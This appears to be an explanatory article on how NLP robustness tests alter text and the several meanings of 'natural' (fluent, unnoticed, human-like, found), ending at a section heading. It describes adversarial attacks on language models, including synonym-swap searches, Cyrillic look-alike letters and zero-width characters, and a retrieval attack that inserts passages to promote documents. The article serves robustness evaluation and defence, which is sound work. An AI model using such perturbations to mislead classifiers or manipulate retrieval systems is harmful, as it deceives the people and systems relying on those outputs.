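# What "natural" means when NLP models are tested on altered text

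## How robustness tests alter text, and what "natural" can describe

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building computer programs that handle human language, such as programs that translate, answer questions or sort reviews into praise and complaint. Researchers usually score an NLP model on a fixed collection of clean texts whose correct answers they know. The people who later use the model write less carefully, and often misspell words, drop punctuation and phrase the same request in many ways. A robustness test measures how well the model handles such variation. The researcher changes the test texts, runs the model again and counts how many answers are still correct.

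Models have improved, but they still lose performance when prompts are altered. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), commercial frontier models started from higher scores than openly released models but lost about as much performance under altered prompts.

Many researchers who design robustness tests want the altered text to be "natural". They use that word for at least four different things, and tests built around different meanings can give different results.

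### What a robustness test measures

A robustness test starts with a text x and its correct label y. For example, x might be the restaurant review "The food was great and the staff were friendly," and y would be "positive". A model f reads x and returns a label f(x). The researcher then changes x into a new text x′ and compares f(x′) with the correct answer. The change is called a perturbation.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, surveyed the many definitions of robustness in the field and put most of them into one formula:

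robust accuracy = E[f(x′) = y′]

Here y′ is the correct answer for the changed text, and E is the expected value, in this case the share of test cases the model answers correctly. The pairs (x′, y′) come from a distribution that differs from the training data. In most perturbation tests, researchers assume that the change doesn't affect the correct answer, so y′ = y and robust accuracy is the expected share of cases with f(x′) = y. A model that labels 80 of 100 altered reviews correctly has a robust accuracy of 80%. The formula suits tasks with a fixed set of labels. It works less well for summaries and other free text, where researchers first need a reliable way to decide whether two differently worded answers match.

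In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide the field by where x′ comes from. In one line of work, researchers perturb existing texts synthetically. In the other, they test the model on data that already differ from the training data, such as text on a new subject, in a dialect or from a different group of speakers. In this second case, called natural distribution shift, nobody has edited an original, so there is usually no x to compare with x′. Wang and colleagues also note that few studies had examined whether a model that withstands synthetic changes also withstands natural ones.

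### Worst-case and average-case tests

A nine-word review has thousands of possible misspellings and rewordings, and a model may handle most of them correctly and fail on a few. Let T(x) be the set of changed versions that the researcher allows. There are two common ways to turn the model's behaviour on that set into a score:

- average-case accuracy = E[share of versions sampled from T(x) with f(x′) = y]
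- worst-case accuracy = E[1 if f(x′) = y for every x′ in T(x), otherwise 0]

Suppose T(x) holds four rewordings of the review and the model gets three right. The average-case score for this review is 75%, but the worst-case score is zero because a single failure makes it zero. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the general form of the worst-case measure, which is the largest loss (a number that grows with the model's error) over all allowed perturbations of each input.

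In practice nobody can check every version of a text, so worst-case tests use a search program, called an attack. An adversarial example is a perturbed input that the search has picked because the model gets it wrong. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source text-attack library TextAttack, describes one run. The model, an older type of neural network, labelled 157 of 200 film reviews correctly (78.5%). A misspelling attack found a successful perturbation for 128 of those 157, leaving 29 correct answers out of 200 (14.5%). This result doesn't show that ordinary typos make the model fail on most reviews, because the attack searched for misspellings that worked and needed about 33 queries to the model, on average, to find one.

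*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the damage caused by searching for harmful changes from the damage caused by changing the text at all. The researchers replaced tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) in encyclopedia passages. In one condition, a program searched for the replacements that would raise the model's loss most. In the other, it put random tokens in the same positions. The researchers measured how far the model's continuation of the passage drifted from its original continuation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the drift for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was 0.18 with random replacements and 0.25 with searched ones. The searched replacements did more damage on average in all six models tested. All six were small, and the experiment gives little evidence about fluent text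 because random tokens make gibberish.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each user request, then reviewed and revised them by hand to keep them fluent and preserve the meaning. They scored each model by its estimated chance of giving a better answer than a reference model. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 29.2% on average across the eleven phrasings, but 9.4% when only the worst phrasing of each request counted. Some of that gap may be noise, since the lowest of eleven imprecise scores tends to fall below their mean.

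An average score can hide changes in individual answers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 text perturbations from IBM Research, describes a test that swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there". Around fifty answers changed on each model, but accuracy barely moved because the swaps corrected about as many answers as they broke.

Requiring changes to be natural affects the two kinds of test differently. In a worst-case test, the requirement limits which changes belong in T(x), and a single bizarre rewording in the set can make the model fail the whole item. In an average-case test, it affects how often each change should appear, and a bizarre rewording that appears once in a thousand samples hardly matters.

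### Validity is a separate question

Replacing "great" with "dreadful" turns the review into "The food was dreadful and the staff were friendly." This is good English, but it is no longer a clearly positive review, so a model that changes its label may well be right. A test that still treats "positive" as the correct answer would then count a correct prediction as an error.

A perturbation is valid if people judge the correct answer for the changed text to be the same as for the original. A fair test requires validity, but a valid perturbation can still be unnatural. The questionnaire in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured the two separately. Readers labeled the sentiment of a text to test its validity, and the same readers judged its naturalness by saying whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

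Changes that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve its correct answer, but not always. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label. In other tests, researchers deliberately change the correct answer to see whether the model's output changes to match. A robust model should then return the new answer, so the formula should use y′ rather than y.

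Researchers often assume validity when they should measure it. Tran measures something close to it by using a language model to judge whether each edit preserved the meaning, but with only six texts and no human readers.

### Why the idea of an invisible change does not carry over

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on images, where validity and invisibility come almost for free. A typical digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out for every input value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and then moved all of them by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

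η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In this formula, η is the perturbation, J is the model's error measure, θ is the model's internal settings, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each value to increase the error. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The classifier changed its answer, although the picture looked the same.

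Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with simple arithmetic. If a model adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the total by ε × m × n. With many thousands of inputs, that shift becomes large. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes tend to cancel out. When they trained a network on randomly disturbed images of handwritten digits, it still misclassified at least 86% of the adversarial ones. Training on adversarial images reduced this to 17.9%.

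Text cannot be changed in such tiny steps. There is nothing halfway between "great" and "good", and replacing one word changes a ninth of the restaurant review. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in language "all changes are perceptible", and that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. TextAttack's documentation makes the point more strongly. It claims that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are identical.

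Some changes to characters, unlike changes to words, are invisible to readers. Computers store letters as numeric codes, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different codes but look alike in most fonts. Tran's catalogue contains a perturbation that swaps these letters and another that inserts zero-width spaces between letters. Both change the sequence of tokens the model receives without changing what a reader sees on the screen. These perturbations are the closest text equivalent to imperceptibly altered images, but they cover only a small part of what researchers want to test.

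For the rest, researchers needed a substitute for invisibility. Some changed only a few characters, so that the new text looked much like the old one. Others allowed visible changes as long as the meaning stayed the same. Morris and colleagues define a text attack as a search for a perturbation that fools the model while meeting constraints such as preserving meaning, staying grammatical and not arousing suspicion. With images, limiting the change to a small number ε was enough to keep the correct answer the same, hide the change and leave the picture looking ordinary. With text, each of these requirements needs its own definition and check, and "natural" came to be used for all of them.

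### Four things the word can describe

"Natural" can mean **fluent**, describing a text that is well formed and easy to read. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used the word in roughly this sense in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, where they set out to produce legible examples that resemble real data. A reader can judge fluency without seeing the original text or knowing who wrote the new one.

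"Natural" can mean **unnoticed**, in that the reader does not see the change or does not suspect that there was one. Whether a change goes unnoticed depends on who is reading and on whether they have both versions or only the altered one. Dyrmishi and colleagues define naturalness as the perception that a human produced the text, and readers can be mistaken about that.

A change is natural in the **human-like** sense if it resembles the changes that people make. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes natural perturbations as the product of habitual usage and inadvertent errors, and distinguishes them from attacks found by optimisation. A person need not have made the change. For example, a program can produce human-like typos by imitating typing slips.

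Finally, "natural" can mean that a text or a whole dataset was **found**, in that somebody wrote it for a purpose other than testing a model and nobody altered it for the test. The natural shift of Wang and colleagues is natural in this sense. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides such shifts into differences between genres, such as news and fiction, and differences between sub-populations of writers or subjects. You can't tell from the words alone whether a text is found, because a program could generate the same string.

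Authors switch between these meanings, sometimes within a sentence. Tran includes a perturbation if it is a natural, meaning-preserving change that "a real user could produce", which is the human-like sense. Tran also includes lookalike letters because the text still reads the same, a reason that concerns what readers notice, although hardly anyone types a Cyrillic letter into an English word by accident. Chan and colleagues describe their six basic perturbations as "naturalistic and synthetic", though a program made all six and one replaces tokens at random.

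### Five test sentences

Five invented sentences show where the meanings pull apart. The starting point is again "The food was great and the staff were friendly."

1. "The food was gargantuan and the staff were friendly." A program has replaced "great" with a supposed synonym.
2. "The food was greаt and the staff were friendly." The "a" in "great" is now Cyrillic.
3. "The food was graet and the staff were freindly." Two pairs of neighbouring letters have changed places.
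4. "Both the food and the service were excellent." A language model has reworded the whole review.
5. "scran was class n the staff were sound" A customer has written this in dialect, where "scran" means food, and "class" and "sound" are praise.

Sentence (1) is less far-fetched than it looks. Morris and colleagues report that an attack called TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which flipped the model's label from positive to negative. The new phrase is grammatical, but few people would choose the word "gargantuan" there. Sentence (2) looks flawless on screen, although it was produced in a highly artificial way. The errors in (3) are obvious but entirely ordinary, whether a person or a program typed them. Although no customer wrote sentence (4), it is fluent enough to pass for a customer's own words.

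Sentence (5) stands in for a review that someone posted, so no researcher edited an original to produce it. A model could also fail on it for a reason that small edits to standard English may never expose. Wang and colleagues point out that images from different sources use the same range of pixel values, while texts from different sources can have different vocabularies. The standard English reviews used to train a model may not contain the word "scran".

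## Natural as fluent: grammar, acceptability and probability

Fluency (how well formed and readable a text is) is the easiest of the four meanings of "natural" to check, because software can score thousands of texts without a human reader.

Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, use "fluency" to mean that readers perceive a sentence as natural. They note that other researchers call this property naturalness, grammaticality or readability, and that the exact definitions vary. Two studies that both report "fluent" altered texts may therefore have measured different things.

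### The parts of fluency

A text is grammatical if it obeys the grammar of its language variety. Researchers cannot observe grammaticality directly. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) calls it a theoretical property, which linguists have to infer from what speakers accept and reject. Researchers can, however, observe acceptability, which *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz et al., 2020) defines as the extent to which a sentence "appears natural to native speakers of a language".

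A sentence can be grammatical without being acceptable, and vice versa. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", makes no sense, and Kann and colleagues cite it as grammatical but unacceptable. They add that people accept ungrammatical sentences in informal settings and in poems.

Readability is how easily a reader can understand the text. "The food the chef the owner hired cooked was great" is grammatical, but most readers will need a second attempt to work out that the owner hired a chef, the chef cooked some food and the food was great.

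Coherence concerns how sentences fit together, so a score for single sentences cannot capture it. Lappin describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), who compared 60 human stories about film images with stories that five language models wrote about the same images. On a combination of five measures, including how consistently a story keeps referring to the same characters and how its topics change, the human stories averaged 0.50 and the models' stories between 0.32 and 0.45. The models' sentences were fluent, but their stories held together less well. Coherence matters much more in a long document than in a nine-word restaurant review.

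### What people's ratings measure

To study acceptability, Lau and colleagues needed sentences of varying quality. They took 50 English sentences from Wikipedia and used software to translate each one into Czech, Spanish, German and French, and each translation back into English. This introduced many kinds of errors and awkward phrasing. Online workers then rated all 250 sentences, the 50 originals and 200 translations, for "naturalness" from 1 (bad) to 4 (good).

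Three separate groups of workers rated the sentences. One group saw each sentence alone, another first read the three sentences before it in the article, and the third first read three sentences from an unrelated article. Both kinds of context pulled the ratings towards the middle of the scale. Bad sentences gained 0.45 points on average, and good ones lost 0.08. Lau and colleagues think that reading the context takes effort and leaves less attention for the sentence. Relevant context also raised ratings generally, probably because it helped readers work out what a clumsy sentence meant.

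The sentences' ranking from worst to best hardly changed. Ratings with and without relevant context had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means no such relationship. But raters who see only one sentence may score the same clumsy edit lower than raters who see the whole review, which makes ratings from differently designed studies hard to compare.

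Raters also disagree with each other. Kann and colleagues used 2,955 sentences that software had shortened, each rated for fluency by three to five people on a scale from 1 to 3. Agreement between the raters was only 0.337, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such ratings are therefore a noisy standard for testing automatic scores.

### Perplexity

Human ratings cost money and time, so many researchers use a language model's probabilities instead. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but that number shrinks with every added word, even in flawless prose. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the n words of the text:

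perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words.

If the words in a four-word text have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4), or about 5.6. Replacing the last word with a strange one that has a probability of 0.001 lowers the product to 0.00001 and raises the perplexity to about 17.8.

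The swap made the last word a hundred times less probable and multiplied the perplexity by 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. In a 20-word text, the same swap multiplies it by 100^(1/20), or only about 1.26. (This assumes that the other words keep their probabilities, but in practice a strange word also changes the probabilities of the words after it.) A researcher who discards every altered text whose perplexity has more than doubled would discard the short text and keep the long one, although both contain the same strange word. A fixed limit on perplexity has the same problem.

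*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of film-review sentences, and reports 395 for "that's a cheat." and 6740 for "that proves perfect cheat." The second sentence is worse English, so it should score higher, but much of the increase is due to the sentence being so short. Each version has about five tokens, counting punctuation. The same loss of probability in a 50-token text would raise the perplexity by only about a third.

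Because of such extreme values, Zhang and colleagues reported medians instead of averages. For two of the models they attacked, the median perplexity was about 165 for the original reviews and 210 for the altered ones. "That's a cheat." is ordinary English, yet its perplexity of 395 is far above both. A researcher who set the limit at 300 would reject this sentence and keep at least half of the altered reviews.

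### Correcting for rare words

Perplexity also rises when a text mentions something unusual. Kann and colleagues compare "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu." The sentences are equally fluent, but "Tuvalu" is a much rarer word, so a language model will probably give the second a lower probability.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for this. It compares the probability of a sentence S in the language model with the probability that the same words would have if each depended only on how common it is in general:

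SLOR(S) = (log P_model(S) − log P_unigram(S)) / |S|

P_unigram(S) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, and |S| is the number of words. Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 0.02 at the end of the sentence and "Tuvalu" 0.0002. Suppose "France" accounts for one in 10,000 words of ordinary text and "Tuvalu" one in a million. Each name is 200 times as likely in this position as in general, so both contribute the same amount to SLOR. But the perplexity of the Tuvalu sentence is more than twice that of the France sentence.

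Lau, Clark and Lappin used SLOR in 2017 to predict how acceptable people would find sentences in several languages. According to Lappin's summary, their best model reached a correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings. *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020) concludes that models in this line of research beat simple baselines comfortably but generally fell well short of human performance.

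Larger models did better. In the 2020 experiment, the best correlations were between 0.70 and 0.74, and SLOR was no longer the best score. It lost to a simpler one called PenLP, which corrects for length but not for word frequency. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives the formula:

PenLP(S) = log P(S) / ((5 + |S|) / 6)^0.8

The correction for rare words doesn't help with every model. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also reports poor results for SLOR with its own models.

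For the shortened sentences that Kann and colleagues studied, SLOR correlated best with human fluency ratings, at 0.454, compared with 0.403 for average log probability per word and 0.325 for perplexity. Average log probability and perplexity contain the same information and rank sentences in the same order. Perplexity does worse because its formula greatly stretches the differences between bad sentences, as it did with "that proves perfect cheat", while people's ratings stay between 1 and 3. Taking the logarithm of perplexity would have removed that disadvantage.

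With all of these formulas, a single strange word still affects the score less in a longer text. This includes SLOR, which also divides by the number of words.

### Why probable text need not be natural

Chomsky used his sentence about green ideas to argue that probability cannot explain grammar. In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this claim with a simple model trained on newspaper text. *Construct a Sentence with Multiple Specified Words* (2022) recounts that the model gave Chomsky's sentence a much higher probability than ungrammatical arrangements of the same words. This result shows that probability carries some information about grammar.

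Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out how much. They split the probability of a string of words s into two influences:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message someone wants to express, and g is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people seldom want to express its message.

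In one of their examples, GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People on Earth usually talk about one moon, and in this case the unlikely message lowered the probability more than the grammatical error did.

Hu and colleagues then pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five datasets and tried to separate them by score. They computed the scores with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, using several formulas, including SLOR. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no formula got above 0.75. The same models did better on pairs of sentences that differed only in a grammatical error, giving the correct version the higher probability in about 80% of pairs.

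For robustness tests, this is a good reason to compare an altered text with its own original instead of applying one probability limit to every text. The comparison is still imperfect, because replacing "great" with "gargantuan" changes the message as well as the wording, and the change in probability reflects both. It is also impossible for found text such as the dialect review in sentence (5), which has no original.

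Low perplexity is also an unreliable sign of natural text because the text people write is not the most probable text, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For example, a review that repeated "The food was great" twenty times would become very easy to predict, but it would not be natural.

Newer models show the same gap. Ilinykh and colleagues measured the perplexity of the film stories with three openly released language models. With Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.58, compared with 14.21 for ordinary human text from the internet and 3.12 to 4.31 for stories by the other models. The human stories also had higher perplexity than any language model's stories when measured with the other two models. Part of the gap may exist because language models resemble one another, which would make one model's text easy for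 another to predict. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used Qwen3-VL to filter out text with a perplexity above 10 would keep the typical machine-written story and discard the typical human one.

Very high perplexity can still be a useful sign that an edit has garbled a sentence. Below that level, lower perplexity doesn't mean the text is more natural, and an attack designed to minimise perplexity may make its output less like human writing.

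### Grammar checkers and model judges

A grammar checker searches a text for spelling mistakes, faulty agreement and other departures from a standard form of the language. Counting the errors it flags takes little compute, and unlike a perplexity score, the flags identify particular words. But a checker flags nothing in an odd sentence that breaks no rule, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The count also grows with the length of the text, so a fair comparison uses errors per hundred words.

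A newer option is to ask a language model for a rating. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked the search component of question-answering systems and had GPT-4o-mini rate their altered documents from 1 to 5. A text scores 1 if its errors make it almost incomprehensible, 3 if it is "understandable but somewhat awkward", and 5 if it "reads naturally with no noticeable errors". They also instructed the model to ignore the content, the meaning and whether the text is an attack.

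This rubric combines the number of errors with the trouble they cause. A text full of harmless typos has many errors but is easy to read, so it has no obvious place on the scale. The rubric also leaves out coherence, which matters here because the attack joins a passage from elsewhere to the document it is meant to promote. In the worked examples, somebody searches for the president of a community college, and the added passages are dictionary-style explanations of words such as "linger". Each passage could be fluent even if the combination makes no sense. Wei and colleagues used a separate model to check whether the passages followed from each other.

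The best recent evidence on how closely model ratings match people's comes from an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026), which Lappin describes. They collected human acceptability ratings for well-formed sentences and for sentences damaged by machine translation, all from material published after the models' training. Then they asked several language models to rate the same sentences. The rank correlation with human ratings, which compares the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them, was 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.88 and 0.84 for two small open models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Probabilities from the open models correlated somewhat less well with the human ratings, at 0.72 to 0.79. A fourth model, LLaVA-1.5, reached only 0.39 when asked for ratings, apparently because its developers had not trained it to follow prompts.

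These correlations are high, but they were measured on translation errors, and an attack may produce oddities that machine translation rarely produces. Jang and colleagues also found that showing an image before the sentence hardly affected people's ratings but pushed the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale.

Model judges could also miss poor readability. People lose track of which verb belongs to which noun as more words come between them. Lappin cites a 2024 experiment in which a large language model, given a few examples, handled subject-verb agreement better than people in almost all the nested sentences tested. A model with that ability might rate the sentence about the owner, the chef and the food as fluent, although human readers find it hard to follow.

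Hu and colleagues raise a different objection to asking models about grammar. They argue that the method underestimates what models know, because answering "Is this sentence grammatical?" requires knowing what the word "grammatical" means as well as how English works. This is a serious flaw in a study of the model's own knowledge, but it matters less to a researcher who only wants a cheap substitute for human raters and can check the model's ratings against a sample from people.

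### A rating question that mixes two meanings

Human ratings avoid many of these problems if the question is clear. Zhang and colleagues' study shows how easily a question can cover two meanings of "natural" at once.

Their method first changes a few words of a film review and then looks for a single synonym that flips the model's answer. In one case, it turned "a charming and sometimes affecting journey" into "a charming and sometimes painful journey". The model labelled the new sentence negative, but switched to positive when "often" replaced "sometimes". The first change can alter the meaning as long as it produces another natural sentence, because the test is whether the synonym swap changes the model's answer.

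To check that the new sentences were natural, Zhang and colleagues had online workers rate 100 originals and their 100 altered versions from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.87 and the altered versions 3.63. They concluded that the altered sentences were about as natural as the originals.

However, the workers scored how likely a sentence was to be an original, not simply how natural it was. The paper's main text says they based this score on grammar. The appendix adds that "original" meant "not altered by computer" and that they were to consider naturalness as well as grammar. The scale ran from "sure adversarial example" to "sure original example".

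A reader who judges the grammar is rating "natural" as fluent, while one who judges whether a computer changed the text is rating "natural" as unnoticed. The two judgments often agree, but they can conflict when a worker gives a single score. In "The food was graet and the staff were freindly", the bad spelling calls for a low score, but the slips look like those of a hurried customer, which calls for a high one. "The food was gargantuan" creates the opposite conflict because its grammar is fine but the word choice looks like the work of a program. A middling score could reflect either judgment or a compromise between them.

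The drop of 0.24 points therefore shows that the changes did little damage to some mixture of grammar and apparent authenticity, but not how much each one changed. Even the untouched reviews averaged less than 4, the value for "likely an original", so the workers were not very confident that real text was original either.

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) separated the questions further in *TextFlint*, a toolkit for robustness tests. They had people rate each type of text change once for grammaticality and once for plausibility. An edit such as "gargantuan" can then be rated grammatical but implausible.

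Neither question covers validity. Zhang and colleagues show what two older attacks did to a review saying that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". One changed "bad" to "great", which reverses the criticism but would pass a fluency check. The other produced "a naughty high school production of lubrication", which should fail.

### Applying the definition to three sentences

The weakness of sentence (1), "The food was gargantuan and the staff were friendly", is its acceptability, because "gargantuan" describes size and so fits "the food" badly. A grammar checker should flag no errors. The sentence will probably have higher perplexity than the original, partly because of this poor fit and partly because "gargantuan" is a rare word. SLOR is designed to correct for the word's rarity while still reflecting the poor fit. On the definition used here, the sentence is still fairly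 fluent.

Sentence (3), with "graet" and "freindly", is less fluent than the original because it is not well formed, although most readers will understand it at once. A grammar checker should flag both words. Perplexity is likely to rise sharply, since language models usually break an unfamiliar string such as "graet" into fragments that rarely follow one another. A version of SLOR that works with whole words could penalize the typos too little, because the correction for rare words that helps "Tuvalu" would also offset some of the penalty for a misspelling, which is rare in all contexts. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* counts misspellings as a separate factor. For a robustness test, the larger difficulty is that a strict fluency requirement rules out ordinary typing errors, which are often what the researcher wants to study.

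Sentence (5), "scran was class n the staff were sound", has no single fluency score. Someone who uses these words every day may read it easily, while someone who doesn't know "scran" may think it is full of errors. The missing punctuation and the "n" for "and" are casual writing habits that have little to do with dialect grammar, but a checker set to standard English would probably flag them too.

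### Whose grammar is the standard?

The definition of acceptability refers to native speakers of a language as if they would all give the same answer. But English has many varieties, and a sentence that is normal in one can sound wrong in another. Grammaticality also depends on the variety, because each has its own rules. Sentence (5) breaks the rules of standard English, but those are the wrong rules for judging whether it is grammatical.

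The usual ways of measuring fluency rely on an unstated standard of English. Lau and colleagues checked that their raters consistently gave the original Wikipedia sentences at least 3 out of 4. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it also makes edited encyclopedia prose the benchmark for good English. Zhang and colleagues recruited raters in the United States, who may not be the right people to judge a review written in a British dialect.

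Automatic scores depend on their training text in a similar way. Kann and colleagues trained their language models on news, and SLOR beat the scores that rely on human-written reference sentences in every type of text they tested except letters. One exception is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check whether a score works for informal writing before relying on it. SLOR also depends on the text used to count word frequencies. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), which uses SLOR as a control in a study of how people judge odd sentences, takes these frequencies from Wikipedia. SLOR's frequency correction can partly adjust for a rare word such as "scran", but not for a sentence structure that is common in a dialect and rare in the training text.

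Second-language learners are often aiming at the standard variety, so it is fairer to describe their writing as a departure from it than it would be with dialect. A learner might write "The food was great and staff was very kind with us." This sentence may deserve a slightly lower fluency score, but real customers write reviews like it, so a model's failure on it would affect real users.

Researchers need to remove garbage such as the "production of lubrication". But if they discard every text below a certain fluency score, they may also discard the writing of dialect speakers and learners, and the robustness score will then mostly measure how well the model works for people who write standard English. A fairer check would compare each altered text with its original and use raters who know the variety it is written in. If a program changes "class" to "grade" in sentence (5), for example,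 the raters should be people who would have written "class".

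## Natural as unnoticed: changes a reader does not see or suspect

Because readers can suspect tampering in a fluent text and accept one full of typos as genuine, many researchers call a change natural if readers don't notice it. Their usual word for such a change is "imperceptible". *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice an adversarial example. The paper notes that asking people is inefficient and expensive, so researchers use automatic measures instead. To judge whether those measures work, researchers must first decide what readers are supposed to miss.

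### Three claims behind "imperceptible"

Researchers use the word for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- **Identical on screen:** the original and the changed text look the same.
- **Unsuspected:** a reader who sees only the changed text does not suspect that a computer altered it.
- **Unnoticed in comparison:** a reader who sees both versions does not notice the difference or, in a weaker form of the claim, notices it and does not mind.

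A change to a text often satisfies only one or two of these. A reader may never suspect that sentence (4), "Both the food and the service were excellent", was altered, but anyone who compares it with the original will see at once that the wording is different.

Some papers use "imperceptible" more broadly. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a case study on Tibetan script, counts a change as imperceptible if the new text is close to the original in appearance or in meaning. By that standard, sentence (4) is imperceptible. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes "visual" from "semantic" imperceptibility. Semantic imperceptibility requires only that the meaning stay the same, even if a reader can see the change. It is much closer to validity (people judge that the correct answer hasn't changed), and calling it imperceptibility wrongly suggests that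 the change is hidden.

### Text that looks identical on screen

Of the four altered reviews, only sentence (2), which has a Cyrillic "а" in "great", looks the same as the original. The other three have visibly different letters or words.

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studies imperceptible changes, which exploit the gap between the character codes a model receives and the shapes a reader sees. The paper counts a change as imperceptible if standard display software shows no difference, or if the difference is too subtle for an average reader to notice in common fonts.

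A search program found hidden changes that harmed all eight models tested, three of them commercial, on tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and the detection of abusive comments. A single change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three could make most of the models useless. These are worst-case results for systems from 2021.

Newer models cope with some of these changes. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) used look-alike characters to alter problems so that they would mislead language models but stay readable for people. It reports that most popular models can often identify the ordinary character that a look-alike stands for, but still fail on some look-alikes. It also shows a supposed look-alike of the digit 7 that looks quite different from a normal 7, so readers would notice some of the characters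 labelled as look-alikes.

Two character codes that look identical in one font may look different in another, because font designers do not have to draw them alike. If a font has no shape for a code, the reader usually sees a placeholder symbol instead.

Sentence (2) is very unlike ordinary typing, because a customer with an English keyboard would have to change layouts in the middle of a word to produce it. What counts as ordinary also depends on the language. According to the Tibetan study, Persian writers regularly use an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, in certain prefixes, suffixes and compound words, but it has no use in most other languages. The character can therefore be normal spelling in a Persian review and a sign of tampering in an English one.

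A failure on sentence (2) also mostly shows that nobody cleaned the input, and is little evidence of how well a model understands restaurant reviews. Boucher and colleagues suggest removing or replacing certain characters before the model receives them, or drawing the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition software. They warn that some applications can't use all of these defences. For example, a filter that deleted every zero-width non-joiner would damage ordinary Persian.

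### Four constraints on altered text

Most perturbations change something readers can see. Morris and colleagues proposed four constraints for these perturbations and illustrated the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the meaning must stay the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammaticality:** the change must not make the text less grammatical, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
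- **Overlap:** the two versions must share most of their characters. A researcher can limit the edit distance, which is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.
- **Non-suspicion:** the new text must appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows Shakespeare will doubt that he wrote "gonna".

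Only the last constraint directly concerns whether a reader suspects a change. Overlap is the nearest equivalent to the small ε used for images, but it guarantees much less. For example, "The food is now great" and "The food is not great" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings.

Sentence (1), with "gargantuan", is grammatical and overlaps heavily with the original, but it would probably make a reader suspicious. The Cyrillic letter in sentence (2) breaks none of the constraints for someone reading on a screen. Sentence (4) keeps the meaning and looks genuine but fails a strict overlap limit.

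The typos in sentence (3), "The food was graet and the staff were freindly", are harder to classify. Morris and colleagues think a text with only a few misspellings may still look unmodified, but Boucher and colleagues write that spelling mistakes "look out of place" and are easy to notice. Both can be right, because a reader can notice "graet" and conclude that the customer was typing fast.

Non-suspicion also depends on where the text appears. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence could look normal in a small child's homework but suspicious in an academic paper. A single suspicion rate therefore applies only to a particular kind of change in a particular kind of text.

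### How often judges suspected altered film reviews

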